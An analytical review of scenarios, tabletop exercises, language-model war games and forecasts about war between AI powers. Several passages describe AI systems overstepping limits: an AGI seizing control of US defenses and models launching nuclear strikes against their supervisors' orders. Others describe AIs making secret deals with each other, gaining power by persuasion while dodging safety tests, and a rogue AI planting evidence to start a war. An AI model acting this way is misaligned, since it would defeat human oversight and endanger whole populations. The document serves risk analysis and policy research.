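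Another of the eight, "The New '90s", also gives the United States a large lead, but China is too weak to challenge it and peace continues. It is unclear from the scenarios how large a lead would have to be to discourage an attack rather than provoke one. In the new cold war scenario, the main danger is that automated weapons start a war by mistake. A narrower lead may therefore make preventive war less likely but accidental war more likely.

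Pavel and colleagues classify the war as a case where AGI development stops. That could happen if the fighting destroyed data centers and chip factories, but a long war might instead lead governments to spend more on military AI.

#### Two superintelligences at war

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), report on a workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. In their "Hypercompetition" scenario, two or more controllable superintelligences exist by 2030. The main danger is "hyperwar", a war caused by competition between AI powers or triggered by AI itself. With only one controllable superintelligence, the main danger is global tyranny. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms control, and suggest that rivals consider rules for predictable, proportionate sabotage and retaliation so that a single incident is less likely to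 escalate suddenly.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, includes a short story about a war between an American and a Chinese AGI. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027. American policy forbids AGI to harm any human. After a few years of enormous prosperity, the American AGI persuades US leaders that only it can protect them from China's, and on May 27, 2030, it takes control of all US defenses. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI decides it is almost certainly under threat and attacks. The two AGIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology within hours. People are left with seventeenth-century technology and do not know who won.

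The trigger is believable, because each side has good reason to fear an opponent that has just taken control of an entire military. The rest of the story is less convincing. Zweibelson doesn't explain why the AGIs don't try to bargain when both have a lot to lose. The AGIs also can't directly harm people, but the collapse would indirectly kill enormous numbers of them. The world had roughly 600 million people in the seventeenth century, so farming at the level of that time could feed less than a tenth of today's population.

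Before any of these scenarios, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a war over advanced AI in *The Artilect War* (2005). He thought humanity would split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called artilects, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate people. He expected a war between them to kill billions later this century. The Terrans' motive is much like that of a superpower that is behind in AI, since they have to strike before the artilects exist. But these groups could divide every country, whereas most later scenarios are about the United States and China.

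### What the scenarios have in common

The table compares the plots.

| Scenario | AI powers in conflict | Takeoff | Trigger or main danger | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Artilect War* | Two human factions | War comes first | Plans to build artilects | Billions die |
| *AI 2027*, race | Two AIs and their countries | Fast | Arms race, but no war | The AIs' joint successor kills nearly everyone |
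| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Two AIs and their countries | Fast | China fears a permanent American lead | Secret deal, then a coup in China |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Three AIs and many countries | Fast | Drone strike on a data center | Secret deal; people keep a quarter of space |
| AI Scenarios, war outcome | Two or more superpowers | Fast | A trailing power sees its last chance | Major war |
| Pavel and colleagues, war scenario | Two states, one ahead | Unclear | China fears permanent decline | Crisis that could become a war |
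| Zweibelson | Two AGIs | Unclear | One AGI takes over its country's defenses | Both AGIs and modern technology destroyed |

Fear of falling permanently behind appears in nearly all of these plots, but only the three stories from the AI Futures Project include secret deals between AIs. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027* and were heavily involved in choosing the events of the 2026 scenario. Because of this overlap, the three appearances of Consensus-1 are closer to one piece of independent evidence than to three.

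The other scenarios aren't fully independent either. Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an example of how AIs might collude, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among earlier scenario studies. Pavel and colleagues also draw on *Situational Awareness*, as does Zweibelson. That 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urges the United States to win the race to superintelligence. But formal models and history also give reasons to take preventive war seriously, so the case doesn't depend on these scenarios agreeing.

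In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They make all AI research public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers. Spreading the technology helps prevent a world war in this scenario, because nobody gets far ahead and everyone can see what the others are doing, whereas the spread of a powerful AI to many countries nearly causes one in the 2026 scenario. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) do not expect governments to follow it.

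None of these scenarios depicts a long war between AI powers. The fighting is over within hours, stops after one exchange or takes place after the story ends. They also don't describe a war after a takeoff lasting decades, when several powers might have had time to build strong defenses. They are therefore much more useful for thinking about how a crisis might start during a fast takeoff than for judging how destructive a war would be.

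## Tabletop exercises with human players

In a tabletop exercise, different players control each side, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result of their choices. The players can surprise one another and the game's designers, whereas in a written scenario the same people decide what every side does.

### How an exercise runs

Intelligence Rising, one of the best-documented of these games, usually has four teams. Two play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, according to the game's page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

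On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some of these choices secret, and it has to commit to them before it knows what the other teams are doing. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices at once, using each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, and often a dice roll. For example, if China tries to steal Alphabet's research, the result depends on both sides' cyber power and the roll.

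The moderator's judgment can affect a game's outcome as much as the dice do. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 players, in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, without requiring any decision from the Chinese team. A moderator who thought an embargo would make China more cautious could have changed the course of the game.

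Designers also differ in how they represent AI. In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that the teams build, and a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. In the RAND exercise described below, a script determines what the AI does. The AI Futures Project has a person play the AIs, so the AIs can bargain, deceive people and take sides.

### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so.

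The findings come from the three main facilitators, who had also helped design the game. Each reread the record forms for their own games and listed the lessons they had learned, and a colleague who hadn't run any of the games then helped them group the lessons. The facilitators had filled in forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they describe most frequencies in words, as the table shows.

| Event | How often |
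|---|---|
| Companies race each other when all research is public | Almost always |
| Someone steals AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| The side that is behind attacks to stop the leader's most advanced AI | "Quite a few" games |
| China invades Taiwan to take its chip plants | About a third of the most recent games |
| The powers agree to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
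| Someone uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns | Never |

The attacks by the trailing side are the most direct evidence on preventive war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, the trailing side saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, and that this could happen even if the AI was safe. In some games, careful safety work was wasted because a rival started a war to avoid living under the winner's values. The facilitators say running the games has made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

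War never improved the outcome of these exercises. It destroyed data centers, killed people, set back safety research, and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI quickly. Seizing Taiwan's chip plants slowed Western companies considerably but didn't stop AI progress.

#### Theft and secret power

Katzke and Futerman argued that a rival that can steal the leader's work has less need to use force. The games suggest that theft can also lead to war. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft on the last turn could suddenly reverse their positions in the AI race, and the facilitators consider this one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war. Both views can be right if theft makes war less likely when a rival expects to fall behind, but more likely when a leader has just lost its advantage.

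Military buildups sometimes caused less instability than cyber buildups. The facilitators suggest this may be because military buildups were public, whereas teams could build up cyber power in secret. Players also seemed to see a cyberattack as breaking fewer norms than a military one, which may have made them more willing to launch one.

#### What good outcomes needed

Good endings almost always required coordination between rivals. Players had the best chance when they recognized the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Agreements often also had to let both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy. Negotiations that started in the final turns usually failed, and hasty agreements often ended in cheating followed by cyber or military conflict.

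Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI also helped, although no team held back a finished system because of safety concerns. In almost every game at least one team pushed for safety, but this didn't guarantee a good ending. Even when everyone kept to a treaty, a dice roll usually decided the final result.

#### How the rules shape the results

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and the ending was bad if any of the systems was unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 80% with one team but only 51% with three. So we can't use the game to test whether having more AI powers is more dangerous, because that assumption is built into its rules.

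The finding that governments react too slowly has a similar problem. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and two policy actions per two-year turn is very few for a real government. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to surprise players. Real progress since then, however, has been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

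Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly shared lessons, so their impressions are not independent. All the conference games took place at effective altruism events, where people tend to be very concerned about AI risk. The game focuses on a few giant companies and gives start-ups only a small role. Most players were also more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, which makes it hard to interpret the finding that China usually acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously.

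### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises last two hours and usually put 10 to 16 people in the roles of senior US officials. RAND's Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

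#### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players act as the president's top national security advisers and have to recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

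The four groups had 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was attacking. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, particularly around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

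Suppose confronting an innocent China would do the United States 90 units of harm, because it might start a war and let the AI spread, while cooperating with a guilty China would do 30. The United States should then confront China only if it is more than 75% sure of China's guilt. If officials worry more about losing Taiwan and swap the two numbers, the threshold falls to 25%. A rogue AI might therefore be able to start a war between states by planting fairly weak evidence.

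Smith and colleagues also found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Players worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis and asked for ways to deter them.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centers and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Players in every run wanted to attack the AI once they knew about it, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in all four runs also saw cooperation with China as vital, and said that setting up a back channel before any such crisis would help.

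The exercise shows how a US government might think about such an attack, but it is much weaker evidence of whether war would follow. Nobody played China, so no one could misread an American mobilization or refuse an offer of help. Players also learned in the second turn who was responsible. In a real crisis, the evidence might stay ambiguous for months, or each government might believe a different explanation.

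#### Other scenarios in the series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of an exercise about a crisis that is closer to an arms race. China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the RAND framework for preventive attack, in which leaders' beliefs about the coming shift in power are one of the main variables.

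Girven adds that the six groups repeatedly wanted a credible way to check technical claims. Such a check could affect the risk of war, since China might respond very differently to a company's exaggerated claim than to a real AGI.

The series also covers biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities that might help, including proliferation monitoring, better early warning of outbreaks and stronger intelligence.

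### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project's games, which informed *AI 2027*, treat AIs as possible powers in their own right. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals from a range of possibilities, some aligned with humanity and some not. One player has described two of these games with very different results.

In the first exercise, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

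The player thinks this happened because the United States had much more to bargain with. If talks failed, it could keep racing and would probably win, as long as the AIs didn't take over. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk of a takeover.

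Each version was a single game, so luck or the choice of players could account for much of the difference. But the explanation fits the bargaining model, in which a side's terms depend on what it would get without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build leverage.

#### How the AIs gained power

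The AIs gained much of their power through persuasion, well before they were superhuman at it. Every important player needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. American companies missed the problem because they tested for outrageous behavior, and this AI, which sought power but was somewhat ethical, avoided it. The player isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games.

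In one exercise, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers containing much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 4 a month. If strikes destroy 80 units, a month's production rises from 4% of the world's existing computing power to 20%. Attacks on data centers could therefore increase the incentive to seize chip factories.

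The game is also relevant to how many AI powers there might be. One commenter expected thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Another participant replied that the game included huge numbers of AI factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The leading company's AIs made up 20% of all AIs at the start and just over half at one point. If computing power stays this concentrated, a world with many different AIs might still have only a few AI powers.

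### How far to trust role-play

Players don't suffer the consequences of a war, even a nuclear one, so exercises may exaggerate how often leaders would attack. But players also don't face the voters, generals and party rivals who might punish a real leader for backing down, so they may find it easier to compromise.

Players can also often tell when a game is about to end. Nobody can punish a promise broken on the last turn, which may explain some of the cheating and fighting in the closing minutes of Intelligence Rising. A real takeoff might have something like a last turn if the winner became impossible to challenge. But real leaders would be much less sure when it was coming, so they might keep their promises for longer.

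The choice of players could bias results in either direction. Most people who join these games already take advanced AI seriously, whereas many real leaders may not, so real governments might be slower to notice a threat and to attack. But no team in Intelligence Rising delayed its AI for safety, even though some players worried about AI risk. Some of these players may have been acting out their low opinion of AI companies.

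The number of runs limits what anyone can conclude about frequencies. If each group had only a 50% chance of making some recommendation, all four Robot Insurgency groups would still make it about 6% of the time. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are much stronger evidence. If each game had a 7% chance of including a team that delayed its AI, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no such team in any of them. But this is evidence of how people behave under the game's rules, and more games wouldn't correct a mistake in those rules.

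An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, which designers build like experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and RAND's exercises are mainly about preparedness. Another War on the Rocks article argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value is in how and why players reach their decisions. By that standard, these exercises are quite informative, because they show that informed people find preventive attack a natural response to some situations, although nobody can turn that finding into a probability.

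### Findings that recur across designers

In all three groups' exercises, players found it hard to arrange cooperation once a crisis had begun. Late negotiations usually failed in Intelligence Rising, RAND's players lacked the diplomatic channels they needed, and nine months was too little time for China in the AI Futures game. This is probably the most reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on any one way of representing AI.

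Players in both Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots also acted more aggressively because they believed the leader would gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures game is a partial exception, since China considered American dominance unacceptable but still played less boldly than Kokotajlo thought it could have.

Taiwan also came up in all three, as a source of chips or as a place where China might act while the United States was distracted. This is weaker evidence because the designers and players all knew beforehand that Taiwan was a likely flashpoint.

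The three groups aren't fully independent, since they draw on overlapping communities worried about advanced AI. More varied designers would help, as would changing one assumption at a time. Smith and colleagues may rerun Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker. If those players still disagreed about whether to confront China, identifying attackers quickly would be less of a safeguard than the first four groups hoped.

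## Simulated crises played by language models

Simulating a crisis with language models costs far less than with human players, so researchers can repeat a game many times and change one rule at a time. The models often choose war in these experiments, but how often depends heavily on which model is playing and on the aims and rules the designers give it.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the best-known of these experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack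 on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450, the score for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing itself. The claim that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games comes from this count. It may be a little too high, because threats against cities score 850 or 950, so a side that only made threats would also count. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If they came in three separate games where nobody used one later, the models used nuclear weapons in 81% of games. King's College London, Payne's university, describes the 95% as games in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

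All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one once. GPT-5.2 launched two, but only because simulated accidents escalated less extreme choices.

No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions, not even a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of the actions taken.

#### The effect of deadlines

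Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory would win. The table shows the average score of each model's actions. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80, and moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scores 175.

| Model | Share of games in which it reached 450 | Average without a deadline | Average with a deadline |
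|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 78 | 200 |

Deadlines made a large difference only to GPT-5.2, which reached 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six games without. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th, when Gemini expected a conventional offensive. A model's restraint under some conditions may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior under others.

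The deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier rounds of that scenario without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

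#### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing it. A lead of five points won the game immediately. A large enough nuclear strike could end the game before the other side had a turn to retaliate, so second-strike capability mattered little. The two sides also could not sign a settlement, and the option of settling is the main reason to expect rational rivals to avoid war.

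For a side about to lose at the deadline, a failed strike was no worse than restraint, so any chance of success justified striking. A real government that did the same could expect to lose its cities. Payne's results are therefore good evidence that models will escalate when escalation wins, but weaker evidence that they would escalate when it could destroy their own side.

### Games with different aims

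*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found much more restraint. Models played two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

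They ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. But the change between their second and third versions was the objective, so an objective may be enough to turn a peaceful game into a nuclear one. This is worrying because an autonomous AI power with strong aims of its own would resemble the player in the third version more than those in the first two.

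*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, also describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. Most of the simulations ended in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining, whereas most of Payne's games ended in outright victory.

The first studies found that models were aggressive and hard to predict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated conflicts among several countries. All five escalated at times, often through arms races and in rare cases with nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions were more common overall. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes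 in the scenario had a large effect. Later experiments have used newer models and longer contests in which players build reputations. Some also vary the number of players or let them communicate.

### More players, known endings and messages

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. For each player, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being the only one who doesn't attack. All games lasted at most ten periods, but Chupilkin told the players this in only one version. Each model played each version 20 times against copies of itself. The table shows how often the games ended in war.

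| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players, known end | Two players, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

Some of the increase with three players comes simply from having another player who might attack, since one attack is enough to end the peace. GPT-5 Mini's 75% with two players is the rate expected if each player independently attacked half the time (1 − 0.5²). With three such players, the rate would be 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The same calculation for all four models gives an overall rate of about 71% with three players. The actual rate was 81%, so the models, particularly Sonnet, also became more likely to attack.

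This supports the view that more powers means more war, but the game leaves out the main reasons extra rivals might discourage an attack. In the game, attacking two rivals is no harder than attacking one, and a player can't stay out of a war and profit from the others' losses.

When players know when a game will end, nobody can punish a promise broken in the last period, as in the last turn of Intelligence Rising. If everyone will attack in the last period, players gain nothing by holding back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Three-quarters of these wars began in the first period. Real leaders would be less sure when the end would come, so the 100% figure is an extreme case.

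The effect of messages is harder to interpret. In this version, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, before players could read each other's messages, so the content of the messages can't explain most of the fall from 65% to 42.5%. The prospect of talking may have made cooperation look more promising, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have been enough to reduce wars.

Chupilkin also gave the models a ranking of the outcomes without saying how far apart they were. Mutual attack could have been slightly worse than peace or catastrophic, so the war rates are weak evidence of how models would act when a war could destroy both sides.

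### Promises and binding agreements

Language models often break promises that nothing enforces. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had them play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate freely and can betray one another. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept a larger share of their promises to defend someone or stay neutral. This is mildly encouraging for non-aggression pacts, though the models may have promised neutrality mainly when they had no reason to attack.

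The players in Payne's and Chupilkin's games couldn't sign enforceable treaties, so the best evidence on such treaties comes from games that aren't about war. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. When the models played once with no way to enforce cooperation, none cooperated. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators increased it the most.

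In this prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they sign a contract that makes anyone who doesn't cooperate give the other player 2. Exploiting a cooperative partner now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with an uncooperative one yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A mediator that acts for players who delegate their decisions to it can achieve the same result if it cooperates when both delegate and doesn't when only one does. Consensus-1 has a similar role in the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

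Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that even self-interested models will choose restraint if an agreement makes it in their interest. But the experiment guaranteed that every contract would be kept, which is the hardest thing for AI powers to arrange. Unequal strength may be another obstacle. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models that wrote their own contracts did poorly at a bargaining task when the two sides' positions were unequal.

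### Sensitivity to models and prompts

The same simulated crisis can unfold very differently depending on which models play it. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which reports on 3,604 games about control of Greenland played with eight models, warns that a government relying on one developer's models would build a single set of biases into its advice.

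Small changes in wording can matter as much. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which models decided whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their country's civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Chinese, 21 when they came from a fictional country and none when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 cases when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same situation. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern. An experiment with named countries may therefore measure a model's attitudes to those countries as well as its willingness to fight.

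The language of the prompt may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) suggests asking in Japanese and notes that Payne ran every simulation in English.

Payne's prompts also described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so Gemini's talk of using its reputation for unpredictability came partly from its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good argument that the models differ, but nuclear use might still be less common with calmer leaders and less alarming scenarios.

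#### Training and awareness of the test

The models' training may push them toward escalation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and says much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but League and Dawson's first two games suggest that training alone doesn't make models escalate.

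Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. Chupilkin told the models in the prompt that they were in a game, and Payne called the countries State Alpha and State Beta. Recognizing a test could make a model fight more freely, since nobody would die, or show more restraint, since researchers might be judging its safety. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### From playing a state to being an AI power

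This research applies most directly to AI that advises governments. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Payne told Axios that AI is already helping to shape human strategists' discussions. An AI adviser's bias toward escalation could matter in a crisis even if people make the final decision.

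In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that planners shouldn't rely on open-ended war games run with language models unless someone can show that this is safe. If a model both plays a country and decides what its moves achieve, the model's assumptions can shape the whole outcome. Matlin thinks the games are more useful for exposing dangerous behavior in the models.

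The experiments are weaker evidence about AI systems that fight for themselves. A model playing a state takes its aims from a prompt and loses nothing when the state loses. An autonomous AI might care about its own survival, have copies elsewhere and plan over years. It might also be much better at bargaining than the models in these games.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. If deployed systems behaved the same way, two governments could agree not to fight and still end up at war because a system disobeyed its orders.

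## Probability estimates from forecasters and experts

No forecasting panel seems to have published a probability specifically for war between AI powers. The closest estimates cover large wars of any kind, catastrophes involving AI, and how many powers will be left at the end.

### War and catastrophe

Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 23% chance that war would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Seven members took part, and their estimates ranged from 18% to 40%, according to *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*. If the risk is the same every year, the 23% estimate works out to about 2.6% a year.

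The question also covers civil wars and wars without advanced AI, so the probability these forecasters gave in October 2024 to a war between AI powers that killed this many people must have been below 23%. Clauset's estimate of 5–6% per decade is lower largely because it is for a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive, or roughly 800 million, die within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

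| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100. So these experts think AI would be involved in most of the danger, but their answers don't show how much of it comes from war. The institute also leaves unclear which wars count, because it describes the catastrophe as "AI-related" in some places and "directly caused by AI" in others. A nuclear war that began because one country feared another's AI project might fit only the first description.

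The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked about war more directly in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of the respondents, 54% believed that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. That figure is not a probability of war. It would be the same whether those respondents thought the risk would rise from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 50%.

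The same practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many of the practitioners must therefore think that AI could escape control without causing a catastrophe, or have a fairly mild loss of control in mind.

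Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Forty percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If both happened, rival states would face sudden shifts in power, and some of the AIs might themselves be powers.

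### A worked example: one winner or several

The forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a 2/3 chance that the leading AI project will try to make its country dominant, and a 1/4 chance that such an attempt avoids existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses power. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome without catastrophe. The essay assigns the remaining 1/3 to attempts at a multipolar outcome, which it estimates avoid catastrophe 3/4 of the time, giving a 25% chance of a multipolar outcome without catastrophe. The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe.

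The author therefore thinks a project is twice as likely to aim for dominance as for a balance of power, but that a balance is the more likely result. The table shows how changing one factor affects the forecast.

| Assumptions | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| The leading project is equally likely to aim for either | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
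| Half of the attempts at dominance avoid catastrophe | 33% | 25% | 42% |

War is not one of the three outcomes. The author thinks a global nuclear war could set civilization back by decades or centuries, after which people would probably face the same choice again.

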